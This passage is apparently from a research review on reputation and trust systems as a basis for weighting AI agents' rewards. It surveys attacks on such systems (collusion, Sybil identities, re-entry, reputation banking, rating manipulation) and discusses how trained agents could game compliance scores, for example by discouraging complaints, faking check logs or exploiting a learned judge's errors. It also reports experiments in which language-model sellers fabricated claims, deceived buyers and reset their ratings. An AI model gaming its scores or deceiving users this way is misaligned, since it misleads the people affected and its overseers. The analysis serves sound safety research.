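Klein and colleagues found no increase in the number of sellers leaving eBay, and concluded that the existing sellers had made more effort. Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan, in *Adverse Selection or Moral Hazard, An Empirical Study*, attribute 49–77% of the improvement in the marketplace to poor sellers leaving or losing market share, and the rest to better service. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because a poor seller that loses most of its customers but keeps trading counts toward the 49–77% but not as an exit in Klein and colleagues' study.

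Both studies suggest that some sellers had behaved worse because buyers were afraid to complain. An agent could benefit in the same way if its compliance score depended on complaints. Suppose a customer-service agent's score drops whenever a customer reports it. The agent could keep its score high by treating customers well, but also by asking dissatisfied ones so many questions that they give up before filing a report. Training would reinforce whichever behaviour earned more reward.

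### Scores that users compute themselves

A record is easiest to fake when the person being scored reports the score. The file-sharing program KaZaA gave each user a participation level, but users could run altered versions of the program that overstated it.

Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina faced this problem when they designed a reputation system for file-sharing networks without a central server (*The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*). In the simplest version, each user's computer, called a peer, calculates and reports its own score, so a dishonest peer can report any score it likes. In the secure version, several other peers calculate the score and settle disagreements by majority vote. A mathematical function assigns these peers, so a peer can't control who calculates its score, and they don't learn whose score they are calculating.

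HAVA avoids self-reported scores because the training program calculates the score from the actions it receives from the agent. But a score is also effectively self-reported if the agent supplies the evidence for it. For example, a delivery robot might have to log that it checked for pedestrians before crossing a road. If the score depends on the log rather than the robot's sensors, the robot can earn full marks by writing the entry without checking.

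### Friends who vouch for one another

Checking that each rating belongs to a real transaction doesn't stop a group of friends, or one person using many false identities (a Sybil attack), from trading among themselves and rating each trade highly. Hoffman and colleagues report that users of the file-sharing system Maze colluded in this way. A defender could look for groups whose members deal almost exclusively with one another, but finding such groups exactly is computationally hard, so existing methods use approximations.

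EigenTrust limits the damage by giving more weight to the opinions of trusted peers. Each peer i first subtracts its bad downloads from peer j from its good ones to get a balance, sᵢⱼ. It then divides its trust among the peers with positive balances:

cᵢⱼ = max(sᵢⱼ, 0) / Σₖ max(sᵢₖ, 0)

Because these shares add up to 1, a peer can't increase its influence by giving its friends enormous ratings. The score tⱼ of each peer is then:

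tⱼ = (1 − a) × Σᵢ cᵢⱼtᵢ + a × pⱼ

The sum adds up other peers' ratings of j, each weighted by the rater's own score. Since those scores depend on other scores, the program starts with a guess and repeats the calculation until the scores settle. In simulations with 1,000 peers, this took fewer than ten rounds. The last term gives a fixed fraction a of all trust to a few peers chosen in advance, such as those belonging to the network's designers. For each of these pre-trusted peers, p is 1 divided by their number, and for all other peers it is 0.

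An example shows why the last term matters. Ann gives all her trust to Ben, who gives 90% of his to Ann and 10% to Xavier, from whom he once downloaded a good file. Xavier and Yolanda trust only each other. Without pre-trusted peers, some trust flows from Ben to Xavier in every round and none comes back, so Xavier and Yolanda end up with all of it. If Ann is pre-trusted and a is 0.2, the colluders end up with only 15%. They would have nothing if Ben had never trusted Xavier, and inventing more friends would only spread the same total over more names.

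In simulations by Kamvar and colleagues, about 87% of downloads were fake when a colluding group made up 40% of the network and peers chose their sources at random. With EigenTrust, about 10% were fake, mostly because honest users sometimes shared bad files by mistake.

Colluders did better when they won some trust from honest peers. In a network where they made up 27% of peers, they did the most damage by sending genuine files half the time, which made 28% of all downloads fake. Dividing the work was more efficient. Some colluders, called spies, sent only genuine files, so peers who downloaded from them had no reason to distrust them. The spies passed the trust they earned to partners who sent only fake files. For about 500 genuine uploads, this produced about 5,000 fake downloads, compared with about 2,500 when every colluder sent both kinds of file.

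The defence also depends on who the pre-trusted peers are. If one of them joins the colluders, it passes trust to the group in every round. Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge that a group controlling more than 40% of the network can influence the votes on other peers' scores. They also acknowledge a weakness in how the system gives newcomers a chance, which is to send 10% of downloads to peers with a score of zero. An attacker can fill that pool with thousands of false identities, each of which sends one fake file and disappears. They suggest charging for entry or requiring a puzzle that computers can't solve, but puzzles protect less as computers get better at solving them.

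EigenTrust would also be a poor basis for reward weighting. Simone, Škorić and Zannone (2012), in *Flow-based reputation*, point out that it only ranks peers. In their example, Alice has rated 1,000 transactions with each of two people. If one has 1 positive rating, the other has 9, and all the rest are neutral, she gives them trust values of 0.1 and 0.9. She would give them the same values if they had 100 and 900 positive ratings. A third person gets 0 whether Alice's positive and negative ratings of them balance out or she has given them 900 negative ratings and no positive ones. An agent whose reward was weighted by such values could gain by being slightly less bad than the others.

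Mutual vouching could also arise in training if agents scored one another's compliance. Two agents that gave each other full marks would both earn more reward, and they could learn to do this by trial and error, without any explicit agreement. A designer could anchor the scores to judges outside the group, as EigenTrust does with its pre-trusted peers, but the agents might then learn to behave well only towards those judges.

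### When the judge is a learned model

The agent can raise its compliance score without influencing any rater if it finds actions that the judge wrongly approves. This is a particular risk when the judge is a trained model, like the one that supplies HAVA's social norms. Varys and colleagues note that nobody can verify that a model that learns norms from data has learned all the important ones.

Suppose a norm model wrongly approves 1% of bad actions. This hardly matters for an agent that ignores the model, because 99 out of 100 bad actions still lower its score. But a learning agent that tries 300 different bad actions has a 95% chance of finding at least one that the model approves, if the errors are independent. That action earns the full reward, so training makes it more frequent. By the end, the model might approve nearly every bad action the agent takes, even though its error rate on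 a random sample of bad actions is still 1%. The agent at the junction had ample opportunity to find such errors, since it took about 7.7 million actions over 35,000 episodes.

A seller who buys ratings has to pay for each one, but an agent that has found an error in the model can exploit it at every step until someone corrects it. The error is also hard to notice because the score stays at 1, whereas a false alarm lowers the reward and gives the designer a reason to investigate.

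HAVA's norm model could have such errors even if it learned perfectly from its examples. At the junction, it accepts any speed between the lowest and highest usual speeds at each moment. Suppose two drivers cover the same road, one at 30 km/h for ten seconds and then at 50, the other at 50 and then at 30. Both average 40 km/h. An agent that drives at 50 throughout stays within the accepted range but is faster than either driver. The range can also include behaviour that no driver showed. If half the drivers stop before a crossing and the others pass at 40 km/h, the model accepts creeping across at 10.

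The experiment showed no sign that the agent exploited this, as its speeds at α = 0.1 did not differ significantly from the drivers'. Comparing whole runs this way could expose an agent that always drives at 50, because its speeds would be distributed differently from both drivers'. But HAVA uses the comparison only to evaluate the finished policy. During training, the score depends on whether each individual action is approved.

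The model also learns any bad habits in its examples, such as the simulated drivers' speeding, and the hard rules correct these only where someone has written a suitable rule. Because HAVA uses the lower of the two alignment values, an agent's action must score well under both the rules and the norm model. The agent can therefore exploit the model's errors wherever no rule applies, which is where the designer relies on the model most.

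An agent's own behavior could also end up among the examples the norm model learns from. With a tolerance of 1 km/h, a car that drives 0.5 km/h above the usual range keeps only half its score. If the designer later retrains the norm model on recordings that include this car, the range may widen and the same speed may keep the full score. The effect would resemble ballot-stuffing, even if the agent didn't plan it.

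A second model can check the first for errors, as the auditing program for language models described earlier does. Even at that program's best setting for one model, an exploit would earn more reward than a genuine response if its reward before scaling were more than about 11 to 16 times as large. The auditor is also a learned judge, so the model being trained may eventually find responses that the auditor wrongly approves.

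Varys and colleagues suggest that future versions of HAVA could account for how often each behaviour appears in the examples. An antisocial act that only one driver in 1,000 commits would then earn less approval than ordinary driving. But some conduct is rare because the situations that call for it are rare. A model based on frequency alone might penalise a car for braking hard when a child runs into the road.

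## What scripted attackers and search algorithms achieved against trust models

Kerr and Cohen tested several of these manipulations against five trust models in a simulated market. In each run, 750 sellers competed for 100 buyers. Of the sellers, 250 were honest, 250 cheated at random half the time, and 250 followed a script. Buyers paid in advance, and a cheated buyer received nothing and found out 14 days later.

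Kerr and Cohen set conditions that made it hard for the attackers to succeed. Buyers always told one another the truth about sellers, and under models that use other buyers' reports, every buyer could hear from every other. The market ran for 1,000 days, and the comparison covers the last 500, when sales had stabilized.

Each run used a single trust model, and buyers chose the seller with the best score. One model was the beta reputation formula. Another was Basic Trunits, in which a seller sets aside trust units to cover each sale. In Tran and Cohen's model, buyers learn only from their own purchases. TRAVOS builds on the beta formula, but a buyer asks others only when it has too little experience of its own, and gives less weight to those whose reports have proved inaccurate. Yu and Singh's model, which is different from the model the con-man exploited, separates distrust of a seller from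 a lack of evidence.

### Profits from following a script

The table shows the average attacker's profit as a percentage of the average honest seller's. A figure above 100 means that the attacker earned more.

| Attack | Tran and Cohen | Beta | TRAVOS | Yu and Singh | Basic Trunits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random cheating | 122 | 63 | 58 | 82 | 0 |
| Reputation lag | 139 | 59 | 74 | 270 | 101 |
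| Re-entry | 5,573 | 229 | 310 | 263 | 292 |
| Value imbalance | 146 | 126 | 225 | 200 | 35 |
| Proliferation | 332 | 307 | 318 | 492 | 521 |
| Combined attack | 6,765 | 288 | 613 | 723 | 578 |

Random cheating was less profitable than honesty under every model except Tran and Cohen's, which performs poorly when buyers seldom meet the same seller twice. Researchers had often tested their models against simple cheats like this, which made the models look safer than they were.

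The lag attackers were honest for 45 days, cheated for 15, and then swapped their accounts for new ones. This worked only once against the beta model and TRAVOS. By the time the attackers returned, buyers had apparently learned which sellers were reliable and preferred them to newcomers.

The re-entry attackers never made an honest sale. They cheated through one account for a while and then opened another. They also advertised every product in the market, including those they couldn't supply, so buyers were less likely to find an honest seller to return to. This strategy beat honesty under all five models. Even Basic Trunits failed, because it started each new account with some trust units.

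The value imbalance attackers were honest on small sales and cheated on large ones, while keeping a minimum ratio of honest sales to dishonest ones. Basic Trunits resisted this because the trust at stake in each sale is proportional to the sale's value. TRAVOS did much worse than the beta model it builds on. Buyers using TRAVOS stop asking others once they have enough experience of a seller, so each has to find out separately that the seller has started to cheat.

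Kerr and Cohen came across a new attack, Proliferation, during their experiments. It involves no cheating. If two unknown sellers offer the same product, each has a 50% chance of making the sale. If one of them lists it through nine accounts and the other through only one, the first seller's chance rises to 90%. None of the five models defends against this, because all nine accounts may deserve their good scores.

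The attackers' profits depended partly on the margins in this market. An honest seller kept 25 cents of every dollar of sales and a cheat kept the whole dollar, so a seller who always cheated could match an honest seller's profit with a quarter of the sales. Under the beta model, the re-entry attackers sold 57% as much as honest sellers and earned 229% as much. If honest sellers had kept 60 cents of every dollar, the attackers would have earned only 95% as much as honest sellers on the same sales.

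### No tuning and no inside knowledge

Kerr and Cohen chose the details of each script, such as the 45 days of honesty, because they seemed reasonable, and did not try to improve them. These attacks could therefore earn more than they did.

The attackers could also profit without knowing which trust model they faced or choosing a script to suit it. In the combined attack, each attacker ran every script except proliferation at once, through separate accounts. A script that didn't work against the model in use made few sales, and its account sat idle at no cost, while the scripts that did work made most of the sales.

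A learning agent with a single score can't copy this, because it can't open spare accounts and a failed attempt lowers the only score it has. The lag, re-entry and proliferation scripts also rely on spare accounts. Of the successful scripts, only value imbalance works with one lasting identity.

Attackers that simply wait until they are trusted can defeat even defenders that learn. *Adaptive Trust Consensus for Blockchain IoT* (Padia, Vaidya and Mangrulkar, 2025) trained three kinds of reinforcement learner to identify malicious devices in a simulated network of 16, about five of which were malicious. Each device had a beta trust score that was harder to raise than to lower. The paper measured success by the F1 score, which is 1 when a defender flags every malicious device and no honest one. Against "sleepers", which behaved well until they had built up trust and then attacked together, the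 F1 score fell to between 0.11 and 0.16.

Attackers that learned did worse than the sleepers. They tracked how well five scripted tactics had worked and usually chose the most successful, but two of the three defenders still identified them perfectly. This suggests that none of the five tactics was good enough against those two defenders.

In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026), AI agents in a network scored their trust in one another during a warm-up and then froze the scores. An attacker that knew which questions belonged to the warm-up answered those correctly, and its later attacks succeeded far more often than if the agents had kept no trust scores. Updating the scores occasionally after the warm-up restored much of the protection.

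### Letting an algorithm find the attack

In *Identifying Vulnerabilities in Trust and Reputation Systems*, Güneş, Tran-Thanh and Norman gave an algorithm a goal and let it search for attacks, including ones that a person writing a script might not think of. (Norman later co-wrote HAVA.) In their simulation, 20 witnesses rated 20 service providers. The attacker was one of the providers and could add a limited number of false ratings through two of the witnesses. Its goal was to climb as far as possible in the ranking.

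Even a few false ratings can be spread over witnesses and providers in a huge number of ways, so Güneş and colleagues let each witness lie about only one provider and had the algorithm try just 1% of the remaining attacks. The attacker still gained at least two places on average against every model they tested, including the beta model, TRAVOS and EigenTrust. The last two were among the most vulnerable, although TRAVOS was designed to cope with unreliable witnesses.

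The best attacks mixed praise for the attacker with false ratings of other providers. In one example with five false ratings, the attacker praised itself once, criticised the second-placed provider once and criticised the leader three times. Its trust score rose only from 0.62 to 0.63, but the leader's fell from 0.72 to 0.62, and the attacker moved from third place to first.

Under HAVA, an agent's reward depends only on its own score, so it would gain nothing by lowering another agent's score. Weighting rewards by rank would give agents a reason to lower each other's scores.

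Güneş and colleagues compared picking attacks at random with a search designed to exploit any tendency for similar attacks to have similar results. Random picking did at least as well against every model and significantly better against three, probably because there was little such tendency.

Random exploration may be enough for a learning agent to find an attack, but training improves a policy gradually, which is difficult when a small change in an attack makes a large difference to the result. A compliance score should be easier to exploit gradually than a ranking, at least through mild violations. Under HAVA, a slightly larger deviation from a norm lowers the score slightly more, whereas a provider's rank stays the same until it overtakes another provider.

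Unlike a learning agent, the search also had access to the trust model and all the ratings, so it could calculate what an attack would achieve without carrying it out. An agent in training has to commit violations to learn what effect they have.

### A search that settled on banking

Staab and Engel, in *Tuning Evidence-Based Trust Models*, studied projects that send calculations to strangers' computers, as SETI@home did. Each project mixes in some calculations whose answers it already has, to catch anyone who returns made-up results. A computer with a good record gets more work and fewer of these checks. Its owner saves effort by faking results, but earns nothing for a batch if the checks suggest that more than 10% of it is wrong.

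Staab and Engel used a genetic algorithm to find the best attack on each version of the trust model. The algorithm starts with random strategies, then combines and alters the ones that earn most over many generations. The strategies could follow any of six patterns, such as faking a constant share of results or a share that rises and falls in waves. In 43% of cases, the best strategy was to be honest for a number of rounds, fake results in one, and start again. No other pattern was best in more than 17% of cases.

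Staab and Engel had included this form of banking among the six patterns, so the algorithm did not invent it. But the algorithm had no built-in preference for it, and also had to find how long to stay honest and how much to fake.

### Planning the worst possible attack

Testing a trust model against a sample of attacks can show that it is weak, but not that it is safe. *Modeling and quantitative verification of trust systems against malicious attackers* (Bidgoly and Torkladani, 2016) therefore presents a method for checking a model against the worst possible attack. The method treats the attacker's task as a partially observable Markov decision process, a series of decisions in which each action affects what happens next and the attacker can't see everything that matters.

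Researchers use the same mathematics to describe an attacker who plans against a trust model and a reinforcement learner with incomplete information. An agent that maximises a weighted reward can therefore face the same kind of problem as the attacker, even if the attacker solves it by planning and the agent by trial and error.

*Benchmarking reputation systems* (2016) used this approach to rank well-known systems and found that robustness depends on the environment as well as the system, so a score that holds up in one task may fail in another.

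Güneş and colleagues consider such planning infeasible in practice because even a single attacker has too many possible courses of action. This is a bigger problem for a designer, who wants to rule out every profitable attack, than for an attacker, who needs to find only one.

### Learners with a reputation to keep

Reinforcement learners have also lived under reputation schemes in experiments, but the researchers mostly wanted to see whether they would cooperate.

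*Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* (Anastassacos, García and colleagues, 2021) studied ten learners playing a game in which a player can give up 1 point to give its partner a larger benefit. After each encounter, a central program labelled the players good or bad. It counted helping good players and refusing to help bad ones as good behaviour. Earlier theory predicted about 70% cooperation when the benefit was 5, but the learners mostly came to ignore the labels and refuse everyone. Even with a benefit of 10, cooperation reached only about 40%.

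A good label is valuable only if other players treat its owner better, and too few of the learners treated well-labeled players better. When scripted players who helped only partners with good labels made up 20% of the group, the learners adopted the same rule. Reward weighting doesn't have this problem, because the training program itself makes a good score valuable from the first episode.

Players in the experiment could not build up credit from good behavior to use later, because a player's label depended only on its latest encounter. One wrong refusal made a player bad, however often it had helped others, and one approved action made it good again.

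The method closest to reward weighting is LR2, which Ren, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested on 400 learners. Each learner plays with four neighbours, who rate its conduct, and its reputation is a running average of their ratings between 0 and 1. If both parts of the reward count equally, LR2 uses this formula:

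weighted reward = (0.5 + 0.5 × reputation) × reward

Unlike HAVA's checks, the ratings follow no fixed rule, because the neighbours learn how to rate as well as how to play.

In one version of the game, two cooperators earn 1 each, two defectors earn nothing, and a defector who meets a cooperator earns 1.3 while the cooperator loses 0.3. Cooperation died out without reputations, and also when learners could see reputations but their rewards did not depend on them. With the weighted reward, the cooperation rate was 98% at the end of training.

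So a reward that depends on a running score can produce almost complete cooperation, and at 98% cooperation there was hardly any gaming. Whether gaming would have increased the learner's total reward depends on how quickly the reputation reacts. Suppose neighbours rate cooperation 1 and defection 0, and each new round of ratings makes up a tenth of the reputation. A learner surrounded by cooperators receives 4 per step if it cooperates and 5.2 if it defects. Defecting once gains 1.2 but loses about 2.1 in total while the reputation recovers. With only six steps left in the episode, the loss is 1.1, so defecting increases the total reward. If each new round made up half of the reputation, defecting would not increase the total even on the last step.

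Episodes lasted 20 steps, and each new one began with a random reputation, so learners had no reason to preserve their reputation beyond the end of an episode. If defecting near the end would have increased their reward, they did not take advantage of it, possibly because their policies received only reputations as input and had no direct information about how many steps were left.

Ren and colleagues did not check whether the remaining defections came from learners with reputation to spare.

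### A learner that chose its victims

Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) give clearer evidence that a learner can manage its reputation in *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They placed one learner among nine scripted partners. Two always cooperated, and the other seven took the learner's reputation into account. The learner cooperated reliably with the seven, but slightly less with the two that always cooperated.

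Song and colleagues interpret this as exploitation, limited because partners shared their opinions and would have spread word of constant defection. The learner's only reward was its payoffs in the game, with no separate reward for exploitation. This is the closest to direct evidence of learned gaming, though the learner's reputation affected how partners treated it rather than weighting its reward.

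The learner may not have found the most profitable strategy. Partners raised its reputation when it cooperated by as much as they lowered it when it defected, and seven of the nine partners were conditional. The learner could probably have defected against the other two more often and stayed in good standing with the conditional ones.

Song and colleagues also had groups of learners develop their own ways of rating one another. In a group where all members shared opinions with one another, the learners learned to lower a partner's reputation after it cooperated and raise it after it defected. They then alternated between cooperating and defecting. This arrangement was stable, but a high score no longer indicated good conduct.

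When learners in a preliminary experiment could also misreport their opinions of others, cooperation fell from about 73% to 47%. This shows that false reports can harm a group of learners, but not whether the learners who made them benefited.

Song and colleagues also criticise LR2's formula because a learner with a good reputation loses more from cooperating with a defector than one with a bad reputation. HAVA avoids this by using a separate formula for negative rewards.

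*Gossip Agents* (Wu and Silva, 2026) gave learners fixed rules for judging others, which is closer to HAVA's checks. In one game, agents harvest apples, which stop growing back in any area picked bare. Agents rate the conduct they can see and share their opinions, and an agent's reputation affects its reward. Sharing opinions led to more sustainable harvesting and higher rewards from the game itself.

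An agent's reputation changes only when others see it do something good or bad. An agent with a good reputation could therefore strip a distant patch of apples unseen and keep that reputation. Wu and Silva's experiments concern cooperation and do not test whether learners discover this.

### How hard an exploit is to find

The scripts and searches suggest that profitable attacks are often common enough to find without much skill. HAVA's formulas support this. The delivery robot that receives its whole reward at step 60 gains by jumping a queue at any of the first 16 steps. If it jumped the queue at one randomly chosen step and complied at all the others, it would profit about 27% of the time.

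An untrained agent doesn't behave like that, because it breaks norms by accident while it explores. Suppose the robot violates a norm on 5% of steps at random. To deliver with a nearly full score, it must complete the last 44 steps without a violation, which happens in only about one episode in ten. In the other nine, later violations have lowered the score before delivery, so an early queue jump brings little or no benefit. The robot may have to learn to comply before it can learn when compliance is unnecessary, and a designer who stops training as soon as it behaves well could miss the second stage.

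Kerr and Cohen gave three reasons why their attackers would have struggled to improve the scripts by learning: sellers get few chances to test a strategy, sales fluctuate for unrelated reasons, and buyers keep revising their opinions. Training under HAVA removes much of this difficulty. Even if only one episode in ten is informative, 35,000 episodes include 3,500 informative ones, and the rule for updating the score stays the same throughout training.

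The good behaviour of the learners in these experiments is only weak evidence that reward weighting is safe, because some could not build up a reputation to exploit later and others could not tell how many steps were left. A simple follow-up would be to give LR2's learners the number of steps left as an extra input, use a reputation that reacts slowly, and see whether cooperation falls towards the end of each episode.

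## What language-model sellers do when a score governs their sales

Researchers have also put language models in charge of simulated shops whose sales are meant to depend on a rating. Each model reads its instructions, past results and current rating, and replies with a decision. It can adapt to what it reads, but it is not trained during the experiment, so the rating does not multiply a training reward. These experiments are therefore only analogous to reward weighting. Unlike the scripted attackers, the models usually had to choose their own tactics.

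### A market with hidden quality

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market with ten sellers and ten buyers, all run by OpenAI's GPT-4o. In each of ten rounds, sellers choose whether to make high-quality or low-quality goods and which quality to advertise. Buyers learn the true quality only after paying, then give a thumbs up or down, which becomes public after a delay.

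Goods advertised as high quality always sell for $8, and the others sell for $3. High-quality goods cost $4 to make, and low-quality goods cost $2.

| True quality | Advertised quality | Seller's profit | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | $4 | $4 |
| Low | Low | $1 | $1 |
| Low | High | $6 | −$4 |

A seller can spend $18 per round on production. It can make four high-quality items and earn $16 honestly, or make nine low-quality items, advertise them as high quality and earn $54.

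The instructions set maximising total profit as the sellers' only goal and mention that a higher rating may attract more buyers. They permit false advertising and include a worked example of the profit it brings, though they don't recommend cheating. From a certain round onwards, sellers can also reset their rating with a command.

### Stated plans to exploit the rating

In every round, Lei and colleagues asked each seller about five weaknesses of reputation systems, taken from Kerr and Cohen. For each one, the seller had to choose between exploiting it and behaving well. The seller's answers did not enter its memory. The table shows how often sellers chose to exploit each weakness, averaged over five runs.

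| Weakness | Situation described to the seller | Chose to exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Exit | This is the last round and the rating will be deleted | 100% |
| Re-entry | The seller has many bad reviews for fraud and can return with a clean record | 63% |
| Initial window | The market has just opened and buyers can't see the seller's history | 43% |
| Value imbalance | The seller can cut its prices to gain a high rating quickly | 23% |
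| Reputation lag | Slow feedback can hide poor quality for a while | 16% |

Lei and colleagues conclude that the sellers exploit these weaknesses without being told to, and favour those with low risk and a predictable payoff. The answers are weak evidence for this, because each question describes the exploit and offers it as option A. The exit question also presents cheating as the way to maximise profit, the seller's assigned objective. The lag question mentions getting caught, so some of the difference between 100% and 16% may come from the wording.

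Two of the questions also fit the market poorly. Sellers answered the re-entry question as if they had a terrible record, whether or not they did. The value imbalance question concerns price cuts, which aren't dishonest in themselves and which sellers in this market couldn't make.

A model's private plan can still predict what it does. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had models write a private plan, announce a move to the other players and then move. In the games where models broke their announcements most often, the private plan already included the break in over 90% of cases. But when GPT-5.2 played a game in which one player must volunteer to take a loss for the group, only 4.5% of its broken announcements were planned.

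How often models broke their announcements also depended heavily on the game. Claude Opus 4.6 broke none in one game and 62% in another, so a model's conduct in one simulated market may be weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

### What the sellers did

The sellers' actions are better evidence than their interview answers. In the runs with interviews, 26% of the items they listed were low-quality goods advertised as high quality, and sellers reset their ratings about 11 times per run, roughly once per seller. In the ratings-only runs that Lei and colleagues used for a later comparison, 13% of sales were fraudulent. The researchers do not explain the difference.

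The comparison runs also show no sign that every seller cheated at the end, although the interviews suggest they would. The sellers together made an average of at least 13 high-quality items in every round, including the last. Since no seller can afford to make more than four, at least three of the ten must typically still have been making them. The number of low-quality items was highest in the first round, at 48, and then stayed between 10 and 13. Some of the 48 were honestly advertised, and sellers may have been trying out the market.

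The ratings had no effect on sales. Buyers had so much money that they bought every item listed, whatever the seller's record. Lei and colleagues point out that a seller that only maximised profit would therefore have cheated in every round. Resetting a rating probably hurt the seller, because the instructions allowed one action per round and a seller that used it on a reset apparently had nothing to sell.

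The experiment shows that GPT-4o sellers sometimes cheat and discard bad records without being told to, but not that they can work out when this is profitable. They seem to have acted on the statement that ratings may matter, even though ten rounds of sales gave no evidence that they did.

### Staking money on a claim

Lei and colleagues also tested a market with warrants. A seller can stake $8 on its claim that an item is high quality. A buyer who receives a low-quality item can challenge the claim for $1 and win the stake, which turns the seller's $6 profit into a $2 loss. If buyers challenge a false claim with probability p, the seller expects to earn 6 − 8p dollars from it, which is less than the $4 from an honest sale when p exceeds 1/4.

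With warrants, fraudulent sales fell from an average of 45.8 per run to 14.0, and honest sales of high-quality goods rose from 216 to 365. Buyers' total gain almost doubled, from $776 to $1,485, and sellers' total profit rose from $1,234 to $1,625. Five runs is a small sample, but the fall in fraudulent sales is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

Sellers seem to have responded to the description of the penalty rather than to the penalty itself. The 14 fraudulent sales earned them $84, exactly $6 each, so sellers seem not to have lost a stake on any of them. The buyers' total also matches a market with no challenges. Either nobody made a challenge or the reported totals leave out challenge payments.

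Warrants were also optional, and goods sold just as well without them, so a seller could have kept cheating at no risk by never offering one. Few did so, which again suggests that the sellers were following their instructions more than calculating profit.

The study repeats part of an earlier experiment with human buyers. *Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI* (Mehta, Nichols and colleagues, 2025) reports about 5,000 rounds of sales with 250 human participants. The AI sellers deceived buyers in that experiment too, and staked claims reduced the deception.

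Enforceable payments also outperformed reputation in a different setting. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models in games where each player gains by not cooperating. The models consistently did not cooperate when they played only once. Contracts that attached payments to particular actions and a mediator that could play on the models' behalf worked best. Repeated play was much less effective when partners changed from round to round and each model had only a record of its partner's past conduct.

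### Bad news for the sellers

Lei and colleagues then posted one of three pieces of bad news in a channel where sellers could message each other. The table shows the average number of fraudulent sales per run.

| News | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher platform fees | 7.4 | 0.0 |
| A loan payment is due | 9.6 | 1.0 |
| Competitors have cut prices | 9.8 | 8.0 |

Warrants almost eliminated fraud in the first two cases but had little effect after the news of a price war. Lei and colleagues suggest that warrants are weakest when profit margins shrink. But prices in the simulation were fixed, so only the text that sellers read changed, not their margins. The two price-war averages are also uncertain, with standard deviations of 6.6 and 7.8.

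Sellers committed less fraud after each of the three pieces of news than in the earlier ratings-only market, which had 45.8 fraudulent sales. The earlier sellers apparently had no channel for messages, so this difference doesn't show that financial pressure makes sellers honest.

### A penalty based on complaints

A platform often can't check what a seller claims. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) studies sellers who write their own product descriptions and may invent attributes, such as "organic" or "fully waterproof". The platform sees only complaints, but some misled buyers never complain and some satisfied buyers complain by mistake.

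The simulated markets used real product catalogues and 30 sellers at a time. Gemma-3-27B, Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash played the sellers. Each seller saw some of its product's true attributes and its rivals' descriptions, then revised its own description. Yang and colleagues measured fabrication as the share of added attributes that were false. They chose markets where sellers offered much the same products, because sellers with distinctive products fabricated very little.

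Instructions to be honest had limited effect. Under competitive pressure, 63–80% of the attributes that sellers added were still false. Yang and colleagues tried six wordings, and only a warning about complaints and lost reputation helped much. It did so only for GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash, whose fabrication rates fell to 48% and 43% when their instructions stressed winning the sale.

Yang and colleagues therefore designed a reputation penalty called CARP. Each seller has a reputation r between 0 and 1, which it sees as a star rating and which affects its sales. After each round, the reputation changes as follows:

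new r = r + ρ(1 − r) − penalty

Here ρ sets the speed of recovery. A reputation recovers fastest when it is low, whereas HAVA's compliance score recovers slowest near 0. The penalty depends on the complaint rate D:

penalty = c × (1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

The constant c sets the overall severity. The threshold τ (unrelated to HAVA's tolerance) creates a deadband, a range of complaint rates that bring no penalty. Yang and colleagues set τ at about 7.5%, somewhat above the roughly 5% of satisfied buyers who complain by mistake, so an honest seller is normally not penalized.

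The factor 1 + λr penalizes sellers with better reputations more severely. Yang and colleagues assume that buyers examine a trusted seller's claims less closely, so the same false claim leads to fewer complaints. With λ at 3.6, a given excess of complaints lowers a reputation of 1 by 4.6 times as much as it lowers a reputation near 0. The platform can't calculate λ from complaints alone because it doesn't know which buyers were misled, so the value depends on an assumption about how trust affects scrutiny.

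A seller that has built up a high reputation loses more of it for the same number of excess complaints, which makes banking reputation less attractive. Under the beta reputation formula, by contrast, a long good record softens the effect of a bad rating.

The deadband worked as intended for honest sellers. They kept all their sales under CARP, but 89% when Yang and colleagues removed the deadband and 96% under a version of the beta formula. CARP also produced the best combined result for buyers and honest sellers with all four models. In this comparison, though, the dishonest sellers also received the notes described next.

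### When lying is free

Yang and colleagues wanted to know whether the loss of reputation itself makes sellers more honest. They added a mechanism called SPARC, which inserts a short note into a seller's input after a round in which its reputation fell. The note states that something the seller changed in its last description is hurting it, and ends with the instruction "Reverse that specific change this round." It does not mention honesty or false claims.

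They compared four versions of the market, which they call arms:

| Arm | Effect of false claims on reputation | Note |
|---|---|---|
| A | None | None |
| B | None | Neutral |
| C | CARP penalty | Neutral |
| D | CARP penalty | SPARC |

In arms A and B, the program kept reputations high whatever sellers claimed, so sellers could lie without penalty. The neutral note was a request to review the wording and organisation of the seller's description. Sellers in arms B and C received it in the same rounds that the matching seller in arm D received the SPARC note. This let Yang and colleagues separate the effect of the penalty from that of an extra prompt to reflect.

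The neutral note changed fabrication by no more than four percentage points. Adding the penalty in arm C also barely changed it, and sellers kept inventing attributes even though they could see their stars and sales fall. Fabrication dropped substantially only in arm D, which had both the penalty and SPARC. When SPARC included a memory, fabrication was 57 points lower than in arm B for Gemma and 62 points lower for Llama, the two models that fabricated most. It was 17 and 34 points lower for the other two models.

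Without the memory, sellers fabricated less after their reputation fell and started again once it recovered. This looks like a con man's cycle of rebuilding trust and exploiting it, but the sellers may instead have lost the instruction that was restraining them, because the note disappeared when their reputation stopped falling. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

The memory is a reminder that the program adds to every round after the first fall in reputation. It is an instruction not to bring back the harmful change, even though the reputation has recovered. With this reminder, false attributes stayed at about 20% for Llama and 16% for Gemma.

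### A seller told to exploit the deadband

The deadband lets sellers lie to some extent without penalty. Suppose 5% of satisfied buyers complain by mistake, 30% of misled buyers complain, and a share f of buyers are misled. The complaint rate is then 0.3f + 0.05(1 − f), which reaches the 7.5% threshold when f is 0.1. If the share of misled buyers matches the share of false attributes, a seller could invent 10% of the attributes it adds each round without being penalized. If misled buyers complained more often, that share would be smaller.

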